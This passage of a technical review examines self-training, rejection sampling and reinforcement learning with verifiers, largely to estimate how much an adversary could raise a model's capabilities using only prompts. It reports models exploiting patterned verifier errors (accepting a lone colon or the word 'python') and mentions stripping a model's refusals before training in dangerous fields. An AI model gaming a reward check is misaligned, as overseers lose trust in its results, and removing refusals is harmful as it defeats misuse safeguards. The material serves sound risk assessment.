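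For Qwen3-4B, the average gain over two tests was 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in coding. Training on the model's solutions without the checks gave average gains of about 2.4 points in mathematics and 3.3 in science, and a loss of 1.6 in coding. Lee and Liang had still lightly filtered these solutions, removing any that were incomplete or lacked a final answer.

Sampling settings may explain why the loss in coding seems to contradict Apple's result. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with very light truncation, so their data was probably much closer to the model's ordinary output, which would leave little to learn. The two teams also used different problems and different versions of Qwen3, which may have contributed.

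The average gain in mathematics was 4.9 points instead of 8.4 when the model checked each solution with a single question about whether it was correct, also asked five times. The gain was also 4.9 points when the model was trained on every accepted solution rather than only the first accepted solution to each problem. The best result may be partly luck. On a 2026 mathematics competition, the chosen setting raised the model's score from 59.3% to 69.3%, while the nine other settings, including the one with no checks, all scored between 60.3% and 64.0%.

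### How close self-checking comes to an answer key

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues at Google, 2026) compared self-checking with a true answer key, using logic puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies. For example, if Anna says "Ben is a liar" and Ben says "We both tell the truth", Anna must be truthful and Ben must be lying. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes a puzzle harder.

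The model made eight attempts at each puzzle and judged each attempt 16 times. Qi and colleagues labeled an attempt correct or incorrect if enough of the verdicts agreed, and discarded it otherwise. They then trained the model on pairs of attempts to prefer the one it had judged correct. Most of the training used puzzles with two or three people, while the test puzzles had two to eight.

One round of this training raised the score of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, from 31.0% to 40.7%. When the model could also criticize and revise its own attempts, it reached 42.2%. Three rounds without revision gave 44.1%, and a round on easy puzzles followed by one on harder puzzles gave 44.8%. The same two-stage training with an answer key reached 53.3%, but the fair comparison for a single round is 46.6%. The table gives the best self-supervised result in each case.

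| Model and training | Before | Self-supervised | Answer key | Share of the answer key's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, one round | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B, one round | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 4B, two stages | 31.0% | 44.8% | 53.3% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B, one round | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |

The 12B model nearly matched the answer key, while the 1B model barely improved. Three of the four thresholds for accepting an answer made the 1B model worse. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Qwen2.5-7B is larger than Gemma 3 4B but was much worse at these puzzles and gained much less.

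The gains were also smaller when Gemma 3 4B trained on a broad collection of questions, some of which had no answer that a program could check. It improved by 1.6 points on a standard mathematics test and 2.9 on problems involving tables. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't tell sound reasoning from plausible mistakes on open-ended questions, though they couldn't rule out that the change of questions was responsible. The gains tapered off beyond about 20,000 pairs. These smaller gains are probably a better guide than the puzzle results to what an adversary could gain on open-ended scientific tasks.

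### Why self-checking needs a minimum of competence

A short calculation, which is not from any of these papers, shows what self-checking requires. Suppose that a share $p$ of the model's attempts is correct. The model accepts a share $a$ of its correct attempts and a share $b$ of its incorrect ones. The share of accepted attempts that are correct, known as the filter's *precision*, is

$$q = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b},$$

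and the improvement over the unfiltered attempts is

$$q - p = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

Filtering gives no improvement if the model never solves the task ($p = 0$) or if it accepts wrong answers as often as right ones ($a = b$). If it accepts wrong answers more often, filtering makes the data worse.

Qi and colleagues measured these acceptance rates on 50 correct and 50 incorrect attempts for each model. Gemma 3 4B accepted 26 of the correct attempts and 21 of the incorrect ones, while the 1B model accepted 16 and 15. On puzzles with two or three people, the 4B model was right 62% of the time and the 1B model 21%. By the formula, filtering would raise the share of correct training examples from 62% to about 67% for the 4B model, but only from 21% to 22% for the 1B model. This estimate is rough, because the samples are small and the actual training also used the rejected attempts,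 but it suggests why the smaller model had so little to learn from.

Revision also improves accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. In a sample of 100 attempts by the 4B model, one round of revision corrected 27 wrong answers and made 12 right answers wrong. The 1B model made nearly as many answers wrong as it corrected.

The model's judgment can improve along with its answers. After one round of training, the 4B model accepted 31 of 50 correct attempts and only 9 of 50 incorrect ones. But a second round on the same puzzles added just 2.6 points to its score. Three rounds raised its success on a single attempt by 13 points but left the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts almost unchanged, at 78.8% compared with 78.0%. The model had mostly become more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally.

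How well a model checks answers also depends on the subject. Gemma 3 4B judged answers correctly 81% to 89% of the time on ordinary mathematics problems, but only 53% to 60% of the time on the logic puzzles. An assessor therefore can't infer from a model's success at mathematics that it could check its own work in virology. These are small models by current standards, and larger ones may judge a wider range of work well, but an assessor would have to measure that in the relevant field.

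### What an adversary with only prompts still has to provide

Assembling the prompts takes some effort. Apple's team took about 10,000 programming problems from existing collections, and Lee and Liang took 53,125 questions in mathematics, 26,041 in science and 9,168 in coding, also from existing collections. In a narrower field, an adversary might have to write the questions, and writing good ones can require expertise, such as knowing that a particular step in an experiment matters before asking why it fails.

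The amount of computing required varies a lot. Zhang and colleagues needed only one sample per problem and trained on eight Nvidia B200 processors, which are high-end data-centre chips. Lee and Liang's main setting uses up to 168 model calls per question, eight to write solutions and 160 to check them. That comes to as many as 8.9 million calls for their mathematics questions. Training the 4B model then took about 49 hours on Google's cloud processors, which is expensive for a hobbyist.

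Some of the experiments also relied on answer keys less obviously. Lee and Liang used tests with known answers to decide which version of each trained model to keep. Zhang and colleagues compared sampling settings by their scores on LiveCodeBench. An adversary with only prompts couldn't make these choices the same way, and might not notice if training had made the model worse. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, tuned their label search without using validation data.

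Refusals are a further obstacle in dangerous fields. If the target model declines a request, training on its unfiltered output would probably reinforce the refusal. The adversary would need to remove the refusals before any of these methods could help.

### Facts that the model lacks

Wen and colleagues built one task that their method was bound to fail. They invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, then asked the model to pick the better poem from pairs in which only one poem contained the word "sun". Nothing told the model about the preference, and the method did no better than random guessing. The model could recognise the word and so apply the rule, but it had no way of knowing that this was the rule they wanted.

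The same limit applies to facts. Suppose an adversary wants the four-digit code to a particular lock, and the model has never seen it. If the model guesses 100,000 times, the right code will probably appear somewhere in its output, but nothing in the model marks it as right. The model could also give the same wrong code consistently, and training on its answers would then make it more confident in the mistake.

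Information theory makes this precise with a standard result called the *data-processing inequality*. Let $F$ be the unknown fact, $\theta$ the model's original weights, $x$ the prompts and $\theta'$ the weights after training on the model's own outputs. If the sampling and training use no other information about $F$, then

$$I(F;\theta') \le I(F;\theta,x),$$

where $I$ measures how many bits one thing reveals about another. The trained model can't contain more information about the fact than the original model and the prompts did together. A test against the real lock would break the condition, because each result reveals something about the code.

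The inequality doesn't limit what a model can work out. The rules of chess determine the best move in any position, but a model that knows the rules may still play badly until it has practised. Self-generated data can help a model combine facts it already has or use them more reliably. But it can't supply a measurement that is absent from the model's training and prompts and can't be derived from them. An adversary could add the measurement to the prompt, but would first have to get it from a paper, an experiment or someone who knows it.

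## What does filtering for correct answers add, and what does it cost?

*Rejection sampling* builds training data by having a model attempt each task many times and keeping only the attempts that pass a verifier's check. The model then trains on those attempts.

### From attempts to training data

The full procedure has six steps:

1. The trainer collects prompts, such as programming problems.
2. The model makes $k$ attempts at each one.
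3. The verifier accepts or rejects every attempt.
4. The trainer puts the accepted attempts into a *retained set*, usually removing duplicates and limiting how many come from one problem.
5. The model trains on the retained set by ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
6. The improved model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

Filtering for correct answers means nobody has to write solutions, but it can only keep solutions that the model already produces occasionally. If the model makes eight attempts at each problem, its chance of producing at least one correct solution (its *pass@8*) is 83% for a problem it solves 20% of the time and 8% for one it solves 1% of the time.

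In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this loop to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They gave a model with six billion weights ten worked examples and had it reason through 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right choice, trained the model on it, and repeated the process. People had supplied the right choices but almost none of the reasoning. Each question had five options, so a blind guess would pass one time in five, and some of the reasoning they kept was probably wrong.

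The loop eventually stalled because problems the model never solved added nothing to the retained set. Zelikman and colleagues got further by showing the model the right answers to these problems and asking for reasoning that led to them. They then trained on that reasoning as if the model had received no hint. With this step, the model reached 72.5% on the everyday questions, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

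Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, decided against such hints because, in early experiments, the hints led to many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning. Their method is a simpler version of ReST (Reinforced Self-Training). ReST mixes human-written solutions into the retained set, but they used only the model's own. They sampled 32 solutions per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, and kept at most ten per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate.

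Training the model on its own correct solutions to about 5,000 mathematics questions, with one solution per question, worked better than training it on human-written ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model's solutions are closer to what it would ordinarily write, which fits what Greenblatt and colleagues found about demonstrations that are easy to imitate. Repeating the process helped in mathematics, where three rounds scored 41.9% and a single round with three times as many samples scored 40.3%. In programming, the second round lowered the test score, probably because the model had overfitted to a small set of problems. In both subjects, the method removed the need for human solutions but still required the problems and either an answer key or a test suite.

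### How reinforcement learning uses the same verifier

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* turns the verifier's verdict into a score for each attempt. In the common version GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt's weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one. If two attempts out of eight pass, each of those gets a weight of about +1.7 and each of the other six about −0.6. Rejection sampling would train on the two successes and ignore the six failures, whereas GRPO also makes the failures less likely. It samples new attempts from the latest model at every step, too, instead of once per round.

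The differences between rejection sampling and GRPO can matter a lot. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a small Qwen model on 100 counting problems of mixed difficulty, using 19,200 attempts for each method. The original model solved 67.3% of new problems, compared with 69.6% after one round of rejection sampling and 78.8% after GRPO. On a narrower set of 73 prompts, GRPO led by 10.9 points, and three rounds of rejection sampling closed 3.2 points of that gap.

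The difference was largest on hard problems, where the GRPO models scored 41% to 58% and the rejection-sampled ones 23% to 30%. This may be partly because only 595 of the 7,961 solutions retained from the mixed set came from hard problems. The experiment covers one artificial task and one model, and Chaudhry cites other work in which filtered training on fresh samples came close to GRPO. Still, an assessor who sees little improvement from a single round of rejection sampling shouldn't conclude that the verifier can't be used to improve the model further.

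### Building the problem from the answer

Answer keys usually come from people, but sometimes a trainer can start with an answer and construct a problem around it. For example, a trainer can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233 and then ask for its two prime factors. This *reverse construction* provides a correct label without anyone having to solve the problem.

*ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes new school mathematics problems by reversing existing ones. Suppose a problem asks how much a shop earns by selling 12 apples at $2 each. The method hides the 12, supplies the old answer of $24, and asks how many apples the shop sold. A second model then checks that the new problem has exactly one answer and doesn't reveal it. Small models trained with reinforcement learning on 1,000 original problems and 1,000 reversed ones did better in 17 of 24 comparisons than models trained on duplicated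 originals. The gains were modest, at most 2.3 points on one standard mathematics test.

Programs suit this approach because a computer can run them. *BenchEvolver* (2026) starts from a working solution to a coding problem, changes it into a more demanding one, and only then writes the problem statement. It runs the new solution to get the expected test results.

In Strozzi's *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a generator picks a random program for editing text and runs it on names, dates and similar strings. The model sees some of the inputs and outputs and has to work out the program. About 70% of the generated tasks were usable, and a random alternative program matched the visible examples only 0.5% of the time.

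A model's attempts aren't random, however. The model found a program that fitted two visible examples on 59.4% of tasks, but it found one that also worked on hidden examples on only 46.7% of tasks. A trainer therefore has to withhold some examples for checking, or the retained set will include programs that fit only the visible ones.

The written question can also fail to match its answer. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that problem descriptions built this way may contain flaws. More fundamentally, someone has to verify the starting answer. A computer can check a multiplication or run a program, but if a model invents a laboratory procedure and then writes a question that the procedure answers, no one has shown that the procedure works.

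### How often an accepted answer is right

The value of a filter depends on how often the model succeeds as well as on how often the verifier makes mistakes. The precision formula for self-checking also applies to an outside verifier, which can have much better error rates. In the usual terms, $P$ is the *pass rate* (the share of the model's attempts that are correct), and the *true positive rate* (TPR) and *false positive rate* (FPR) are the shares of correct and incorrect attempts that the verifier accepts:

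$$\text{precision} = \frac{P \cdot \text{TPR}}{P \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-P)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) show that if a model keeps generating answers until a verifier accepts one, the chance that the accepted answer is correct approaches the verifier's precision. They also tested 37 models as verifiers and found that a model usually helped more when it checked answers from a different model family than when it checked its own. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

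Suppose that a verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts. The table shows its precision for two false positive rates.

| Pass rate $P$ | Precision, FPR = 0.05 | Precision, FPR = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 49% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 65% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 15% |

The verifier in the middle column rejects about 95% of incorrect attempts in every row. But at a pass rate of 0.05 there are 19 incorrect attempts for each correct one, so the verifier accepts about as many incorrect answers as correct ones.

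High average accuracy can hide this problem. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.5 and the other half have a pass rate of 0.05, the first verifier's retained set is 87% correct overall, but only 49% of the examples from the harder half are correct. The model also has the most to learn from those harder examples, since a filter supplies more bits when it accepts fewer attempts.

More attempts don't help if the model can't solve the problem at all. If the filter accepts 5% of wrong answers, 32 attempts at an impossible problem have an 81% chance of producing at least one accepted answer, and every accepted answer will be wrong. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that correct answers are hard to pick out in practice when they make up 1% of samples or fewer. Majority voting fails there because a rare answer can't become the most common one, and a model trained to score answers also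 did poorly.

### The mistakes that real verifiers make

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects measurements of verifier errors from 58 studies. The first two rows below are for a standard set of mathematics problems, and the third is for a scoring model tested partly on artificially corrupted answers. The precision columns apply the formula to the measured rates.

| Verifier | TPR | FPR | Precision at $P=0.5$ | Precision at $P=0.05$ |
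|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program comparing answers with a key | 89.6% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Language model as judge | 83.8% | 33.6% | 71% | 12% |
| Cautious scoring model | 60.8% | 2.0% | 97% | 62% |

The scoring model rejects nearly two-fifths of correct answers, but it gives much cleaner data than the judge. Whether a verifier mostly rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones depends on the subject and on what it checks. Programs that compare answers tend to reject correct ones written in an unexpected format, and on general science questions they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Test suites for code more often accept wrong programs, because no suite covers every case.

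Some verifier errors follow a pattern that a model can learn to exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response containing only a colon. In one reinforcement learning experiment, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model ended up solving 0.6% of problems instead of 85.6%. Random errors did far less damage. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, a model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. Repeated rejection sampling could plausibly be vulnerable to patterned errors too, since any response that tricks the filter becomes a training example for the next round.

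### What precision is worth in training

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the quality of the filter affects what a model learns. In the first experiment, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights had to turn a short description into a complete project for Godot, a free game engine. After training on 111 reference projects, the model attempted 25 tasks from four kinds of game that it hadn't trained on, and 8.8% of its projects launched without errors.

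In each round, the model made eight attempts at each of the 111 training descriptions. The filter started every project in the engine and kept only those that ran without errors in reading the code or loading the files. In the first round, 73 of 888 attempts passed, and 67 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and kept at most two projects per description. They added these to the reference projects and trained a fresh copy of the original model.

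| Round | Passing projects added | Training descriptions covered | Clean launches on new tasks | Launched and fitted the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 67 | 48 of 111 | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 123 | 77 of 111 | 30.9% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 186 | 101 of 111 | 42.2% | 14.4% |

Repeating the training with three random seeds produced a similar increase, to 43.7% on average. The whole process took tens of hours on one high-end processor.

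The last column comes from a separate model that read the description and the code but had no part in the training. It rated about 57% of the launching projects as fitting their descriptions at the start and about 34% at the end. The trained model improved at making the right game, but improved much more at passing the filter's test. An adversary who filters with an easy substitute for the real goal should expect the same result.

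A lenient filter erased the first-round gain. It only opened and closed each project, and it accepted 887 of the 888 attempts. Zhou and colleagues took 67 projects from this pool, 54 of which failed the strict test, and the resulting model's projects launched cleanly 8.6% of the time. Adding 67 extra copies of reference projects gave 5.6%, so the first-round gain did not come from having a larger training set.

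The second experiment used introductory programming problems and a smaller Qwen model, which solved 20.4% of 470 test problems before this training. The researchers trained it on 1,300 of its own solutions, chosen in three ways. Solutions that passed every test raised the score to 25.5%. Solutions that passed at least half the tests, but not all, raised it to 22.5%. Solutions that were valid code but failed at least one test left it nearly unchanged at 20.3%.

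They then built training sets of the same size from the same problems, each with a known share of correct solutions. The final column shows what the gain would be if it were exactly proportional to precision.

| Precision of the training set | Gain in test score (points) | Proportional gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.70 |
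| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The match is very close, and it also held when the researchers analysed 320 of the problems separately. We would expect a proportional loss if the model learned nothing from wrong solutions and they only took the place of correct ones. But another test suggests that the wrong solutions also did some harm. Removing a quarter of the correct solutions lowered the score by 0.91 points, which could have been chance, while replacing that quarter with wrong solutions lowered it by 2.17.

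### Why discarding correct answers costs so little

Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when the filter rejects correct solutions. They collected 48 attempts at each problem, hid three quarters of the correct ones, and filled a training set of the usual size from the remaining correct ones. The score fell by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a quarter of the training set with wrong solutions lowered the score by 1.58 points.

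One correct solution to a problem can usually replace another, so it matters little which ones the filter removes, as long as enough remain. The experiment kept the same number of examples for every problem, but in practice a strict filter might remove the only correct solution to a hard problem. Lee and Liang encountered this problem with self-checking, where stricter checks could leave too little training data if the model had made only a few attempts.

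The result also doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. When a filter rejects a correct attempt, the training set only loses an example, but GRPO counts the rejection as a failure and trains the model away from a correct solution. Zhou and colleagues used GRPO to compare a verifier that accepted wrong solutions at a 25% rate with one that rejected correct solutions at the same rate. By the true tests, the model's attempts during training scored 0.63 with the first and 0.61 with the second, compared with 0.70 with a perfect verifier. Scores on new problems differed in the same direction but varied too much to be conclusive.

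More attempts don't make up for a poor filter. Going from 8 to 32 attempts per problem added 1.62 points with the strict programming filter, but a statistically insignificant 0.31 with the filter that required passing only half the tests. The strict filter with 8 attempts still scored higher than the weaker one with 32. Both filters run the same tests, so the strict one needs no extra computation to check each attempt, although fewer attempts pass.

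These experiments involve two kinds of programming task and fairly small models, and the game results rest on only 25 test tasks, so the exact proportionality may not hold elsewhere. Before treating the retained set as a substitute for expert data, an assessor should estimate the verifier's false positive rate on the target model's own attempts, at the model's actual pass rate.

### The price of a correct example

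If each attempt costs $g$ to generate and $c$ to check, and a share $P \cdot \text{TPR}$ of attempts is both correct and accepted, the average cost of a correct accepted example is

$$\frac{g + c}{P \cdot \text{TPR}}.$$

The prices below are illustrative. An attempt costs $0.01 to generate, the automatic check costs $0.001, and the expert check costs $50. The verifier is assumed to accept every correct attempt.

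| Pass rate $P$ | Automatic check | Expert check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.02 | $100 |
| 0.05 | $0.22 | $1,000 |
| 0.005 | $2.20 | $10,000 |

At a pass rate of 0.05, a set of 500 correct examples would cost about $110 with the automatic check and $500,000 with the expert. The expert has to read 20 attempts on average to find each correct one, and generating those attempts costs almost nothing compared with the reading. A verifier that wrongly rejected three quarters of the correct attempts would raise the cost per correct example from $0.22 to $0.88 with the automatic check, which few adversaries would notice, and from $1,000 to $4,000 with the expert.

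The formula leaves out the cost of building the check. Writing the test suite or compiling the answer key can take the same expertise as writing demonstrations. If the check costs $10,000 to build, it adds $20 to each of 500 examples. Having a model build it is risky. *VerifierBench* (2026) evaluates checking programs that models wrote for other models' tasks. In one batch, 68 to 75 of the 222 programs rejected every attempt, right or wrong. Such a program has a true positive rate of zero, so it would never produce an example, however many attempts it checked.

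### From writing to checking

Where no automatic check exists, an adversary must choose between paying an expert to write demonstrations and paying one to check the model's answers. Ignoring the cost of generation, checking is cheaper when $P \cdot \text{TPR}$ exceeds the price of a check divided by the price of a demonstration. If a demonstration costs $500 and a check costs $50, checking is cheaper only if the model is right more than 10% of the time, so at a pass rate of 0.05 the adversary would do better to pay for demonstrations.

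*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an inexpensive filter for mathematical proofs that runs before expert review. A language model searches each proof for possible errors, first as a whole and then in smaller and smaller parts. The model then examines each suspected error separately and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Judging a particular objection turned out to be easier than judging a whole proof.

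Their formula for the number of proofs an expert must read to find one valid proof is

$$1 + \frac{(1-P)\cdot\text{FPR}}{P\cdot\text{TPR}},$$

which is one divided by the first filter's precision. With no filter and a pass rate of 0.05, this gives 20 readings. Nie and colleagues set their filter to lose no more than 5% of valid proofs. On university competition problems, it then rejected 70% of invalid ones, and 90% after extra training. On research-level problems, the figures were 58% and 62%.

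At the same pass rate, the trained filter would reduce the expert's readings per valid proof from 20 to about 3 on competition problems and between 8 and 9 on research problems. At $50 per reading, a valid proof would cost roughly $150 for competition problems and $430 for research problems, before computing costs. Both are below the $500 for a written demonstration, but a slightly lower pass rate would eliminate the saving on research problems.

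Filtering still requires an expert. Nie and colleagues chose the filter's strictness using proofs whose validity they already knew, and an adversary would need some expert-judged examples to do the same. Someone must also make the final judgment on the attempts that pass. The expert's work may therefore shift from writing answers to checking them. The amount of work depends on how often the model is right and whether a reliable automatic check can replace the expert, which varies between fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

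## Does training on its own correct answers give a model new abilities?

The filter keeps only correct answers that the model already produces, so training on them may only make rare successes common, which is called *amplification*. If so, a higher score after training reflects an ability the model already had, and the training is a form of elicitation.

The loop could also enable a model to solve new kinds of problems. Suppose a model solves one kind of problem 5% of the time and a harder, related kind almost never. Training on its correct solutions to the easier problems might raise its success rate on the harder ones to 1%, which would provide correct solutions to those problems for the next round of training. If this continued, the loop itself would create the capability, and a test of the original model wouldn't show how capable an adversary with enough computing power could make it.

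### How to tell amplification from new reach

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Pass@k for a set of problems is the average of the individual problems' pass@k scores. Suppose a base model (the model before this training) solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 50% on one but lowers it to 0.5% on the other.

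| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% |
| 8 | 34% | 52% |
| 64 | 96% | 64% |

The trained model is ahead with up to 14 attempts, after which the base model is ahead. Training could make the second problem harder for the model if that problem needs an unusual approach. When most correct answers in training use one approach, the model learns to use it on every problem, including those where it fails.

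Researchers interpret a crossover like this as a sign of amplification, because the base model could already solve both problems given enough attempts. If training had mainly enabled the model to solve problems the base model couldn't, the trained model should stay ahead at large $k$. However, the test compares averages, so a trained model could learn to solve a few new problems and still fall behind because it can no longer solve a larger number of old ones.

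### A small experiment without a teacher

Strozzi ran this test on the text-editing tasks from the previous section, where the model has to work out a program from examples. The verifier runs each program and checks that its output exactly matches the right answer, so it makes no mistakes. Strozzi used no model larger than the one being trained, and the training data never included the hidden programs behind the tasks, so any improvement had to come from the model's own verified solutions.

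The model was a version of Qwen with four billion weights, small enough to train on a single graphics card. Strozzi fine-tuned it for the task before the comparison began, then put it through two rounds of self-training. The test set had 200 easier tasks and 200 harder ones, and some of the harder ones were built from longer programs than any in training.

| Test tasks | Attempts | Before self-training | After self-training |
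|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easier | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Harder | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

Strozzi repeated the training four times from scratch. In every run, the trained model was ahead at 8 attempts and the starting model was ahead at 64. The gains also shrank between rounds. Averaged over the four runs, the pass@8 score on the easier tasks rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. If each round had enabled the model to solve new problems that the next round could train on, the gains might have held steady or grown.

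The training data did not show that the model's range was narrowing. While collecting that data, the model found more distinct correct programs per solved task, rising from 2.79 to 4.05, but after training it still solved fewer tasks in 64 attempts. Qi and colleagues similarly found that self-checked training made the model more reliable but did not consistently teach it to solve much harder problems.

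This is good evidence of amplification in one narrow setting, with one small model, one artificial programming language and two rounds. Strozzi also points out that a perfect verifier only reinforces programs the model already finds, and nothing in the method encouraged the model to explore.

In the game-building experiment by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, training raised the share of the 25 test tasks for which the model produced at least one launching game in 32 attempts from 84% to 100%. Because the trained model succeeded on every task, the starting model could not overtake it with more attempts. On the four tasks where the starting model had failed all 32 times, Zhou and colleagues estimate that it would need 25 to 35 attempts to match one attempt by the trained model. If that estimate is right, the starting model could already do these tasks, but only rarely.

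### The dispute over reinforcement learning

The larger dispute is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses the same kind of verifier. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this training mostly amplifies abilities the base model already has. They compared models before and after it on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts.

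In one experiment, they trained a seven-billion-weight Qwen model on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

These figures are for GRPO. Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms after a similar amount of training, and models trained with three of them matched or very slightly outperformed the base model at 256 attempts. Most of the loss in the table came later in training, after most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy.

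They also checked which problems each model solved. In a 30-question mathematics competition, a trained model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 its base model solved. Another trained model solved 20 of about 50 programming problems, including one its base model had missed.

With so many attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. The answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. Of the six questions the base model had answered that they could judge, it had produced at least one sound solution to five. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

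Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. According to Strozzi, it reported that prolonged reinforcement learning raised pass@k at every number of attempts, and that the trained model solved problems the base model had never solved. One example was graph colouring, which means colouring a set of points so that no two connected points match. The trained model could handle larger graphs than those it was trained on.

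*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) retested the released ProRL models, with up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks. Several of its authors had also worked on ProRL. On a hard set of graph-colouring problems, the base model was right 12% of the time on one attempt and the trained model 96%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every problem, so this large improvement was amplification of an ability the base model already had.

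On three types of puzzle, including graph colouring with 20 points, the first ProRL model stayed ahead of the base model at the largest number of attempts. Across 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the base model missed, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Those 48 are about 6% of the 841 questions the base model missed. ProRL therefore seems right that reinforcement learning can let a model solve new problems, while Yue and colleagues seem right that it usually narrows the overall range of problems a model can solve.

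### Why the studies disagree

ProRL trained its models for much longer than most studies do. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second ProRL model trained for 3,000 steps on tasks in mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. Its training also used periodic resets and other measures to keep the model exploring.

Longer training alone probably doesn't explain the new abilities, because it often further narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues followed a different training run on a model of the same size. After 30 steps, the model had gained the ability to solve 13 olympiad problems and lost the ability to solve 22, with 256 attempts at each. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

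*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why reinforcement learning can lower pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts at a problem is correct. During training, the model commonly makes eight attempts at each problem. If one is correct, the model probably solves the problem about one time in eight, so its pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. In the paper's experiment, training for 20 passes through the problems instead of 5 raised the average single-attempt score on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

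Chen and colleagues also found that, early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. More problems went from solved to unsolved, so the average did not show this gain. When the researchers trained only on problems with no correct attempt out of eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. With no correct answers to reward, this training makes the wrong answers the model has just given less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers.

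Other work from 2026 supports training on failures. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a method that learns only from rejected answers outperformed the base model, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. GRPO had the best single-attempt score but fell below the base model at 512 attempts. Ordinary training still often narrows a model's range. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose by 2.1 points with one attempt but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts, although that drop equals one question in 30.

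Much larger models may go through both stages. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion weights. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its single-attempt accuracy kept improving. Even so, they describe the early rise as unlocking abilities that were dormant after the original training, and they regard the knowledge from that training as a firm upper limit. A rise in pass@1024 shows that the model can solve more problems within 1,024 attempts, but it doesn't show that the model has gained new knowledge.

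The starting point may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly trained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. It suggests that narrowing happens when supervised fine-tuning has already shown the model solutions to the same questions. That explanation is incomplete, because Yue and colleagues also found narrowing in mathematics models that had no such fine-tuning. The original model could also still overtake the reinforcement-trained one when both are given more than 32 attempts.

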